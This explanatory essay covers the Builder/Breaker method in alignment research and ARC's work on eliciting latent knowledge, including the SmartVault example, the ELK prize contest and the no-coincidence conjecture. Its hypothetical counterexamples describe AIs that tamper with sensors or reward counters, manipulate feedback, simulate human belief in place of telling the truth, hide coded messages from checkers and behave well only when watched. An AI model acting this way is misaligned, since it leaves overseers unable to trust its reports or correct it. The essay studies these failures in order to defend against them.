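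Shah offered a template that seemed to pass this test. The designers overlook some circumstance, and the AI learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails when the overlooked one arises. Christiano said that he starts from something like this, but also wants to know which features of the rule and the circumstance get people killed. He can't ask for every detail, because a fully specified model might have a billion parameters, so he asks for more a limited number of times and then accepts that the story is plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah said he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions, but meant this more as a comment on his own abilities than on the method.

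The difficulty of judging when a story is detailed enough still counts against the method, at least as something to teach. If an experienced researcher can't tell, two careful Breakers may reach opposite verdicts on the same proposal. Christiano's demand for a cause of disaster excludes Shah's template, which would otherwise defeat every proposal and so be no help in evaluating any of them, but it doesn't settle how much more detail the Breaker has to supply.

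Another commenter tried to place Christiano's standard on a ladder of five, according to what would satisfy the researchers:

1. Naive alignment: they can tell a story about how the method works. The commenter expected many AI companies to stop here.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. The commenter expected this of the better companies, those with large and respected safety teams.
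3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure. The commenter took this to be Christiano's standard.
4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they can also write out an argument that the method won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true and contain no value-laden terms. The commenter thought that MIRI advocated this.

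The commenter pointed out that the third standard depends on what "plausible" means. Strict players will reject most of the Breaker's stories and end up near typical-case alignment, while lenient players end up with ordinary paranoia.

Christiano saw little difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia, and no need for a firm line. He said it is fine if the most plausible failure anyone can think of becomes less and less plausible over time, until it is obviously absurd. He regarded the security mindset as a later stopping point for the same work. If researchers search for a while without finding a failure story, they can start asking why there don't seem to be any, and try to write an argument that there can't be. Demski, whose robust plan belongs at this stage, presents the game as a good way to understand the security mindset.

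Christiano lets a story be as strange as the Breaker likes until it contradicts a clear assumption about reality that researchers might want to rely on. The researchers should then say exactly what the assumption is and why it excuses the failure. He gives the "strategy-stealing assumption" as an example, which is roughly the idea that people can use their own AIs to do anything an unaligned AI can do to gain influence, and do it just as effectively. Once he adopts such an assumption, he discards the stories that violate it.

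This could make things too easy for the Builder. One commenter had designed an agent with safety interlocks, and asked whether the Builder could just assume that the agent was unlikely to wrongly predict that the interlocks would stay intact if it destroyed them. Demski's rules allow this if the Builder states the assumption and can defend it. But the assumption fits badly with Christiano's aim, because it is a guess about what the AI will learn, and he wants methods that work whatever the AI learns.

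### Counterexamples are not predictions

An agent wireheads when it seizes control of its own reward signal. A cleaning robot might alter the counter that records its reward instead of cleaning the floor. Demski says he could easily forgive someone who read the alignment literature and concluded that researchers are confident this will happen. He attributes the confusion to readers taking a Breaker's statements as forecasts.

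The Breaker claims only that rewards can't rule out wireheading. One robot might want clean floors, while another might want a high number on the counter. As long as cleaning is the only way to raise the number, both robots clean and get the same rewards, so nothing in training distinguishes them. They behave differently only when they can reach the counter. Predicting that a particular robot will tamper with it would require evidence about which goal training tends to produce, and the Breaker's argument doesn't provide any.

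Suppose a Builder's plan relied on wireheading, perhaps by assuming that an AI that escaped human control would just set its own reward to the maximum and leave everyone alone. Demski thinks this plan would be about as hopeless as one that relied on the AI not wireheading. The Breaker would answer the first plan with "What if the agent doesn't wirehead?" and the second with "What if it does?" The Breaker can raise both possibilities without contradiction because each is a counterexample to a different plan, not a prediction.

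Demski describes a serious attempt by Everitt and colleagues to fix the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback only on the situation it is in. If it tampers with the counter, the number goes up, so its feedback can never contradict the idea that the number is what matters. Everitt and colleagues propose letting people give feedback on other situations as well. For example, people could describe a robot that has tampered with its counter and give that situation a low value. Demski calls this significant headway, but he offers a new counterexample in which an agent judged by people elsewhere might try to manipulate them.

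Demski mentions evidence that systems sometimes manipulate their feedback. He says he would worry about highly capable systems doing this even if nobody had ever seen it happen. That worry is reasonable when deciding whether a plan is robust, but it doesn't justify permanently giving up on ordinary reward training, the habit Turner complained of.

### Breaking many plans at once

Wireheading is a useful counterexample because it applies to any plan that relies on feedback alone. The feedback may fit what people are trying to teach, but it will also fit a precise model of how they give feedback. An agent with such a model may try to get good marks by any means. The human simulator in ARC's report, which tells people what they would believe anyway, is a counterexample of the same kind. An objection that one of the auditors might be off sick would be less useful, because the Builder could hire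 a third without anyone learning much.

Christiano and colleagues usually begin with a broad idea that many training methods could share, and the Breaker first tries to defeat all of those methods at once. The Builder fills in more details only if that proves difficult.

A commenter called Ofer gave a broader story of failure, which applies to every competitive method that relies on helper AIs. A helper must be able to create safe AIs or judge whether others are safe. It must also be too limited to plausibly be egregiously misaligned, or else researchers must be able to detect its misalignment in time without another helper. In Ofer's story, no AI meets both conditions, so researchers eventually train a dangerous helper with nothing to check it. Ofer compares this with evolution. The first mammal was limited enough but not useful, humans may be useful enough but are not limited, and no creature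 on the path between them seems to have been both. Ofer answers the possible objection that evolution was not a search for such a creature by saying that nobody knows how to search for one among AIs either.

Ofer's story covers a great deal, but it depends almost entirely on the supposition. A Builder could defeat it by describing a single helper that met both conditions. The story is most useful as a reason to ask anyone proposing helpers which one comes first and why people can trust it.

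At the other extreme, the Breaker may have only a small technical objection. Demski takes this as a good sign, because a Breaker who thought the whole outline was doomed would have done better to give a counterexample to it. A small objection therefore suggests that the plan is plausible on its own terms and needs more precision before anyone can judge it. Demski calls the stage of informal plans and objections the early game and the stage of formal ones the late game.

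Demski admits in a footnote that the sign isn't fully reliable, because a Breaker may feel that a whole plan is doomed but be able to find only technical flaws. Demski thinks the objections are useful even then. They improve the plan if the feeling is wrong, and at least rule out the Builder's versions one by one if it is right. A technical objection can also be more serious than it first appears. For example, the guarantee for quantilizers depends on whether hidden costs can be negative, even though this looks like a detail in the proof.

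### Are the imagined AIs too simple?

The AIs in Christiano's stories simulate physics at a low level or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms. He agrees a neural network wouldn't learn anything like this in practice, and says many people therefore doubt whether the stories are useful.

His main answer is that a method which fails on a simple AI will probably fail on a complicated one. He expects powerful networks to do some things that resemble logical deduction or modelling physics, among many other things. He also hasn't seen an alignment method that works because the AI is complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have a desirable property in some part, such as a neuron people can easily understand, but less likely to have it in every part, which is what a safety argument usually needs. He still requires the simple AI to be capable, and players can reject a story if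 its AI would be too weak to do what happens in it.

Christiano and colleagues defend their own simplification in a similar way. They often assume that an AI reasons with a Bayes net, a network of facts in which each fact has a probability that depends on others. Real systems will be messier, but such an AI is logically and physically possible, so a method meant to work in every case has to work in this one. They also tried several other simple designs and found similar counterexamples to all of them.

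This is a good answer to a Builder who claims that a method works whatever the AI learns. It is weaker against a Builder who relies on how neural networks actually learn. That Builder might argue that training builds on simple features it finds early, and so never arrives at the tidy, deceptive AI in the Breaker's story. This argument doesn't depend on complexity as such, and the Breaker has to answer it by explaining how training would produce the tidy AI, not just by pointing out that such an AI is logically possible. Christiano tries to do this when he checks whether training would find some other model more easily.

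Success on simple AIs is also a poor reason to accept a method. Christiano thinks a method is more likely to work on simple AIs and fail on complicated ones than the reverse, and he would consider complicated ones next. Simple AIs are useful for finding flaws, provided the Breaker then checks whether the flaw depends on the simplification. In the story about atoms, the simulation was impossible, but the difficulty didn't depend on it and remained when Christiano took it out.

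## A complete example: ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues play nine rounds of the game on one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The aim of ELK is to get an AI to report what it has learned about the world but doesn't show in its ordinary output.

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. It is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. Like the AI in Christiano's story about the hacked cameras, this AI chooses the actions whose predicted video people should like best. ARC calls the model that predicts the videos "the predictor."

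The vault can fail in the same way. If the AI's plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the video looks perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC doesn't want people to depend on staying ahead of an AI that is searching for ways to fool them. Sending someone to inspect the vault might not be enough either. Christiano and colleagues note that in the worst case, the AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

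But the predictor must have computed that the diamond would be a fake, or it couldn't have predicted the video so well. The Builder therefore adds a second output to the predictor. This output, called the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in plain language. If people could ask whether the diamond would still be in the room and get a true answer, they could reject any plan that removed it, even if they didn't understand how the plan worked.

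To win a round, the Breaker has to describe a reporter that understands the question but gives a clearly false answer even though the AI knows better. The best sign that the AI knows better is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, so it sticks to cases that leave little room for dispute. Suppose somebody secretly replaces a chair with an identical one. An AI that thinks only in terms of physical fields may have no concept of a chair, but if it reports that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, the report is still plainly false. ARC leaves aside the question of whether a strawberry that an AI has built from scratch is really a strawberry.

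### Two reporters with identical marks

The Builder's first idea is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does, including any clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. They answer questions about each video, and training adjusts the reporter to match their answers. The Builder hopes that the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI takes over. This seems reasonable, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to translate that into answers.

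The Breaker describes two reporters that would both get full marks. The direct translator reads off what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. The human simulator takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. When people ask whether the diamond is in the room, the two answer as follows:

| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
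|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal, in plain view | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber carries it out in front of the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and tapes a crude drawing of it over the lens | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it behind a screen that shows a perfect picture of it | No | "No" | "Yes" |
| The AI's plan swaps it for a fake that nobody can tell apart | No | "No" | "Yes" |

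No number of extra examples like the first three would distinguish between the reporters. Adding the last two would make things worse, because people would label them "yes" and training would then penalize the direct translator for correctly answering "no".

To describe what each reporter does, the Breaker has to assume something about how the AI reasons. In ARC's test case, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, whose linked variables stand for facts about the world. One variable might be the voltage on a wire and another whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor is given the first part of the video and the actions. It fills in those variables, then calculates how likely different values are for all the others, including those for the rest of the video.

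The two networks may divide up the world differently. The human network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and picks the matching human value. The human simulator copies over only the video and the actions, then infers the rest using the human network. If the robber has left no trace that a person would notice, it concludes that the diamond is safe.

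Real AIs are unlikely to be this tidy, but ARC accepts the test case because a worst-case method has to work on every possible AI. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be strange for a reporter to be honest about a messy AI's knowledge but fail here, where they can say exactly what an honest answer involves. They say the arguments extend directly to richer probabilistic models. They also expect the basic idea to apply to many other kinds of AI, though this is less obvious.

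The Breaker has not shown that training would produce the human simulator. Modern AI systems learn mostly through gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network, each meant to reduce its errors. Neither reporter makes any errors in training, so it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would produce. Under the worst-case standard, that uncertainty is enough for the Breaker to win.

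### Getting better answers to train on

The human simulator does well because the people who label the videos know only what they can see. The Builder therefore has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

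The Breaker answers with a better simulator, which reasons like a person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It also finds number 9, so it does as well in training as the direct translator. It fails only later, when the AI uses a trick that depends on physics people don't know, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The Builder has ruled out a careless human simulator, but not one that fails only when the answer depends on facts no human knows.

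The next strategy is to teach people those facts. AI assistants suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. The operator uses these results to make harder training examples. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that a method such as debate has made the assistants honest.

Christiano and colleagues answer that "gradient descent is more efficient than science", at least in some possible worlds. Gradient descent can use any adjustment that improves the predictor, even one that nobody can explain. The assistants have to reach the same knowledge by steps that people can follow, which may take far more computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the AI that predicts protein shapes, might take much less computation to train than a model that could explain why each protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK has to be competitive, so the assistants can't use much more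 computation than the predictor did. If they reach that limit before they have learned everything the predictor has, a reporter that simulates people with assistants will pass every test and still miss some tampering.

The Builder then tries imitative generalisation, in which people adopt whatever model of the world best helps them predict the videos. The Breaker replies, as in Christiano's story about atoms, that the best model may not include diamonds or robbers at all. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world.

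The Builder can still answer that people could study the AI's network directly rather than try to rediscover everything in it. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code. Without it, humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules it contains. With the code and a video of the world it produces, people might match its parts to familiar objects in only a few years, because the right match would make obvious sense once they found it. But the Builder would have to explain how people could recognise the right match for any network they might be given, and ARC couldn't do that.

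Matching the AI's concepts to human ones, which ARC calls ontology identification, is still a narrower problem than ELK. ARC says ontology identification could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty. ARC also concluded from the rounds that better training data would not be enough, so the Builder turned to differences in how the two reporters work internally.

### Making the human simulator more expensive

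The Builder now adds a penalty to training, so that gradient descent reduces the sum of the reporter's errors and the penalty. Since both reporters answer every training question correctly, only the penalty affects which one training favours. The Builder therefore needs to penalise something that the human simulator always has more of than the other reporter.

**Complexity.** The Builder proposes penalising complex reporters, because the human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's network. The Breaker imagines a larger predictor. The human simulator needn't grow, because the people it simulates stay the same, but the translator may now have to work out how many people are in the room from a description of atoms or fields. If the simulator takes a million lines of code, the penalty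 favours a translator that takes 100,000 lines, but not one that takes ten million. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question doesn't solve this, because even a single concept can become arbitrarily hard to translate.

**Computation.** Penalising computation might favour the translator. The predictor has already done the hard reasoning, so the translator might only have to look up the result, while the simulator has to reason through the human network for each question. But lookup could also be slow if the predictor had 10¹³ variables. Whether the penalty works then depends on how hard the training questions are for the simulator. A question about the contents of an encrypted message would be extremely hard for it, but might also be too hard for the translator, in which case it wouldn't help to separate them. The Breaker's counterexample is a world in which the training data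 contains no question that is hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. ARC found this much more hopeful than the earlier counterexamples, because well-chosen training questions might still overcome it.

**Dependence on later calculations.** The predictor may calculate that a robber takes the diamond before it calculates what the rest of the video will show. The translator can answer at that point, but the simulator needs to predict what people will see. If a robber puts up a fake screen that tears after the theft, for example, the simulator can't answer until the tear has been calculated. The Builder therefore adds a penalty that counts all the calculations the predictor did to produce the information the reporter uses. The penalty also counts the reporter's own calculations, because otherwise the reporter could avoid it by starting from the predictor's inputs and redoing the work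 itself.

The Breaker then invents a more careful robber, who hacks the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is hacked, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it determines that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. It reports that the diamond is safe and receives a smaller penalty than the honest reporter, which has to determine whether the theft happens.

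**Working with too many predictors.** A direct translator is specific to one predictor. If it locates the diamond by comparing variables 38 and 187, it will give nonsense answers when attached to a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with many predictors, and the Builder can penalise it for that. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This would take a lot of memory if the predictor were complicated, but even an enormous predictor can have a short description, for example if it tracks countless atoms that all obey the same few laws. The Breaker can therefore reuse the huge predictor that defeated the complexity penalty, adding only the assumption that it is easy to describe.

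**Inconsistency.** People could also compare the reporter's answers in different situations. Suppose two situations are almost the same, but people can see the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating people. To avoid being caught this way, a bad reporter might have to consider a huge number of other situations before each answer, and telling the truth might be less work. The Breaker answers that a reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply, and that this might not get harder as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is "very far from watertight". The Breaker still wins the round because the Builder can't rule the possibility out.

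ARC's researchers ended without a method that worked, but they were fairly optimistic. They had at first expected the hard part to be finding any penalty that favoured the direct translator. But several of their penalties seemed to do so in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

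### The prize contest

ARC held its contest in January and February 2022. Entrants could win without solving ELK. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy could win $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the Breaker would need a new one. A proposal that was new to ARC could win $50,000 if it was promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea. ARC could also publish new counterexamples during the contest, which later entries had to handle.

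ARC listed the features of a world in which all its existing strategies fail. In that world, the predictor's network is far larger than the human one but has a shorter description. Simulating a person is easy, while direct translation takes an enormous amount of computation. The AI can sometimes predict what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Some tampering leaves no trace that people could ever find and doesn't resemble any tampering they could recognise. Entrants had to either show that their strategy worked in such a world or argue that some of these features were impossible or contradicted each other.

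ARC also told entrants that the Breaker usually attacks a strategy by assuming that the AI chooses its answers to get the best possible score in training, then asking whether the strategy would still work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the 30 proposals it had received from 25 people before 14 January. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports awards totaling $70,000 to eight people, although it lists only seven names. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. ARC would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 if he had not been on its board.

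ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Nobody won the full $50,000. The quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had also considered. ARC may have already found most of the natural ideas, but the entrants had also started from its description of the problem and its list of counterexamples, which would tend to lead them to the same approaches.

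The human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, whether or not the diamond is really there, so many entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a human simulator's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to what happened to the diamond. It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then answer as if that world were real. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

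Other entrants looked for the model of human thinking that a human simulator must contain. If another AI could use the reporter's internal calculations to predict how people behave, the reporter was probably a simulator, and training could penalise it. ARC's counterexample was an obfuscated human simulator, which contains the model in a scrambled form that is useless for anything except answering the questions. Many researchers think it's possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn from running it. Scrambling makes the simulator more complicated, but if it started out much simpler than the translator, it could still be simpler afterwards. The same counterexample defeated two proposals to penalise a reporter if it could easily be adapted to other predictors.

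The largest group of prizewinners wanted to reward reporters whose answers helped another AI, for instance by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. A truthful description should help with this, but so would a message coded in the reporter's choice of words. Entrants tried to prevent such coding by allowing only a few possible answers and checking that the answers were consistent. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information in its answers about things the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. ARC awarded these proposals prizes because this counterexample required a further pessimistic assumption about the world.

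Marks proposed that the reporter's answers shouldn't change much when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might put up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second, and the camera misses it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. It is hard to define a small change in the world, though. Training can measure changes in the predictor's internal state, but the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would then barely change the internal state, even though the sentence would describe a very different world.

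Demski suggested using the reporter to experiment on the predictor during training. Each experiment would change the predictor's internal state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, then let the predictor recalculate everything that depended on the change. People would judge whether the new answers made sense together. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that learns to detect these changes, uses each one as a code for which made-up scenario to describe, and gives the answers a person would expect in that scenario.

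Another group proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first reporter would be honest because translation is easy when the predictor is simple, and each later one would need only a small update. ARC relates this to a common hope among AI researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will remain so. But a predictor might gradually begin to use a completely different way of modelling the world. An honest reporter would need a whole new translation for it, and adding a human simulator might be easier. The reporter would then tell the truth about some of the AI's knowledge and simulate people for the rest.

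Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the AI's knowledge. ARC gives reasons to think this is possible, but nobody knows whether it would be true of a real AI. If a Builder could show that it would be false, many of the defeated proposals would be viable again.

### From asking the AI to explaining it

In its accounts of its research in 2025 and 2026, ARC reports no training method that overcomes all these counterexamples. After the contest, ARC began to focus on explaining why neural networks behave as they do. It described its paper on "formalizing the presumption of independence" as central to its approach to ELK. Presuming independence means assuming that two quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

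The vault example shows why explanations might help. On an ordinary day, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If people had an explanation of why the predictor normally predicts a diamond on camera, they could check whether it still applied when the AI proposed a new plan. If it didn't, they could reject the plan without knowing what had gone wrong. Researchers call this approach mechanistic anomaly detection.

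ARC doesn't require these explanations to be proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the digits of π look random, but proving that they are evenly distributed seems out of reach. ARC instead assumes there is no structure until someone points some out.

This approach works only if surprising behaviour has a reason someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar idea the no-coincidence principle. In 2025, ARC turned it into a precise conjecture about circuits, a step into what Demski calls the late game.

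The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers reversible circuits, which turn one string of 3n bits into another in a way that can be undone. It focuses on circuits in which no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, the inputs are 30 bits long, and 2²⁰ of them, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. If a circuit has this property, something about its design almost certainly explains it.

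ARC conjectures that somebody could always write that reason down fairly briefly. More exactly, there is a checking algorithm that reads a circuit and a note about it, and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of what it reads. It has to meet two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the odd property, there is a reasonably short note that makes the algorithm accept.
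2. For 99 per cent of random circuits, no note makes it accept.

The second condition rules out an algorithm that accepts everything. But the algorithm can be wrong about up to one per cent of random circuits, so the note doesn't have to be a proof.

The conjecture would be very hard to disprove, because disproving it would also prove that P is not equal to NP, a famous open question in computer science. If P equalled NP, that would mean, roughly, that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A computer could then quickly find out whether a circuit had the property without needing a note, and the conjecture would be true as long as random circuits rarely have the property.

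Critics have still looked for weaknesses in the principle. In *refuting NCP*, a blogger argues that it should hold for many systems for "dumb reasons" but not in general. The blogger later noted that some of the evidence in the post didn't count. Another critic suggested a way to generate circuits that might have the property for no reason. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, answered that small circuits made this way turned out to have very obvious structure that explained the property. This is reassuring, but larger circuits could hide their structure better.

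Hilton, who leads research at ARC, said that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits had the property more often than expected, since a circuit having it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. He also said that ARC doesn't think every coincidence has a reason. Out of about a thousand things that each have a one per cent chance of happening, around ten should happen by luck.

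Later work has extended the conjecture without settling it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks, which are closer to what ARC cares about, and takes no position on whether it is true. The outputs of random circuits become independent exponentially fast as the circuits grow, but the paper shows only a slower, polynomial rate for the networks, which makes it harder to argue that a strange pattern couldn't be due to chance.

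### Competing with random tests

In 2025, ARC took up the more concrete goal of estimating how often a network behaves in a particular way, with greater accuracy than running it on random inputs would give. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical network whose output is catastrophic only if three independent events all happen, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so random tests would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each chance separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

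ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random tests could in the same time. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network is.

The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic". ARC hasn't defined this formally, but the main idea is that the algorithm must never assume that cases it hasn't seen are like those it has. Suppose it estimates a network's average output at 0, then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Random testing would give an estimate of 1. Without an explanation for the result, the mechanistic algorithm's estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 if n is large. This would be a strange way to judge a coin, but it makes sense for an AI that might behave well only when people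 can check. Such an AI, like a human simulator, would have a perfect record in training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had some success with networks whose weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts, are random. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of one standard type of these networks more efficiently than random tests do. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on earlier work, reports that methods that look inside a network can also beat simple random testing at estimating the chance of rare outputs.

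Trained networks are harder because someone has to find the structure that training has put into them. The ARC researcher says that there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find good simple examples would be a huge red flag. The obfuscated human simulator is also a special case of a more general problem. Training might scramble a network's structure so thoroughly that no analysis of the finished network would reveal how it works. ARC therefore plans to watch the network while it trains and record new structure as it appears.

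Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of this work closest to the vault example, is mostly on hold. Nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture, and the researcher can't say how it would work. *Heuristic explanations*, an outside overview, estimates that the whole agenda has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and joined OpenAI's board that September, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour.

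The Breaker raised much the same doubt about AI assistants in 2021, when ARC supposed that gradient descent might find knowledge far more efficiently than people and their assistants could explain it. ARC now hopes to use gradient descent to find the explanations too. An algorithm would use these explanations, so people wouldn't have to understand them, which removes one reason for the extra work. But nobody has shown that a search for explanations could keep up with the training of a large model.

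Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as a backup in case they do. He says one of the main arguments against a project like ARC's is that developers could push the existing methods much further. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

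## Why the rounds are repeated

ARC played nine rounds on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) without finding a method that worked, but its researchers were still fairly optimistic. They thought the failed rounds had taught them something about the problem. Christiano and Demski give several reasons to expect repeated play to teach such lessons, though each reason has limits.

### Looking for one failure at a time

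Christiano's first reason for repeating the rounds is that players can work quickly if they look for one failure story at a time. A commenter on *My research methodology* called this misleading, because a safe method has to survive every plausible story. To know that it does, researchers would seemingly need to understand its behaviour fully, which they had hoped to avoid.

Christiano replied that players can work fast until they have an algorithm that is hard to fault, and he thought they were far from having one. He left open how close such an algorithm would be to one that works, though he suspected it would have the right basic structure. This is a good argument for using fast rounds to find a candidate, but approving it may still be slow.

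Programmers have automated a similar loop, as another commenter pointed out. The players want a proposal x that is safe in every plausible world y. Write P(x, y) for "x is safe in y", and keep a list, Y, of the worlds that have caused trouble so far:

1. Pick any x, and start with nothing in Y.
2. Look for one world y in which x fails. If there is none, x is the answer.
3. If there is one, add it to Y and find a new x that is safe in every world on the list.
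4. Go back to step 2.

Nobody has to think about every proposal and every world at once. Someone arranging a meeting for 100 people can work the same way. They suggest a time, wait for an objection, and then suggest a time that suits everyone who has objected so far. They might settle on a time after hearing from only ten people.

The comparison is weakest at step 2. The organiser can ask all 100 people whether the time suits them, and a computer can sometimes prove that a program has no failing input, but a Breaker who can't find a failure may have run out of ideas.

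### What the next proposal inherits

When Christiano needs a new algorithm, he starts from how earlier ones failed, as he did when he moved from human feedback to AI assistants and then to imitative generalisation. Demski likewise suggests keeping a growing list of types of counterexample.

A Builder can learn too narrow a lesson, though. In the ELK rounds, when better training data defeated a reporter that simulated a careless observer, the Breaker proposed one that simulated a more careful observer. A Builder who keeps fixing one case at a time may end up with a proposal that handles every case raised so far but few others.

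Christiano cites his own history as evidence that the lessons accumulate. Ten years before his 2021 post, he felt fairly hopeless about the problem. He then came to think that people could judge an AI's actions and not just their outcomes, that assistants could help people judge better than they could alone, and that imitative generalisation might overcome the biggest remaining limitation. He admits he was often rediscovering what others already knew. Outsiders also can't easily check his sense of progress, because none of these steps has yet led to a method that works in the worst case.

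Players can also conclude too much from a counterexample. Demski compares the game to a search in which each counterexample changes the players' guess about how promising a branch is. When they get stuck elsewhere, they should go back to branches they had given up on. In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he suggested that Turner's complaint might really be about people who skip this step. As the rounds continue, players have more abandoned proposals to remember to reconsider.

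### Failures that keep coming back

If several very different proposals fail for the same reason, the difficulty probably lies in the problem they share. Hacked cameras, wireheading and the human simulator are all ways for an AI to earn good feedback without doing what people want. Demski concludes that any robust plan has to establish confidently that the AI won't do this. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, deliberately uses such repeated failures in training.

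A flaw in a proposal can take years to recognise. Christiano remembers discussing the translation problem at a workshop in about 2016, when he thought the learning itself might happen among the AI assistants, which would then have the missing knowledge. By early 2018 he had decided that iterated amplification needed something fundamentally new. He says the difficulty should have been obvious earlier, but there were too many possibly broken parts to give each the attention it deserved.

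A failure may also recur because the same people keep looking for it. If one small group writes all the failure stories, the failure it favours will appear often even if other problems matter more. ARC's contest brought in outsiders, but they had read ARC's counterexamples first. Repeats are better evidence when they come from people who reached them independently, or from different kinds of work.

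### Words that need defining

Demski also watches for words that keep coming up, such as "agent", "optimization" and "values". Suppose the Builder assumes that an AI which only answers questions is not an agent and so won't resist correction. The Breaker describes an AI that chooses its answers to influence which questions people ask next. The two can't agree on whether this AI violates the assumption until they define "agent". If the same dispute comes up over several proposals, the definition would be worth working on.

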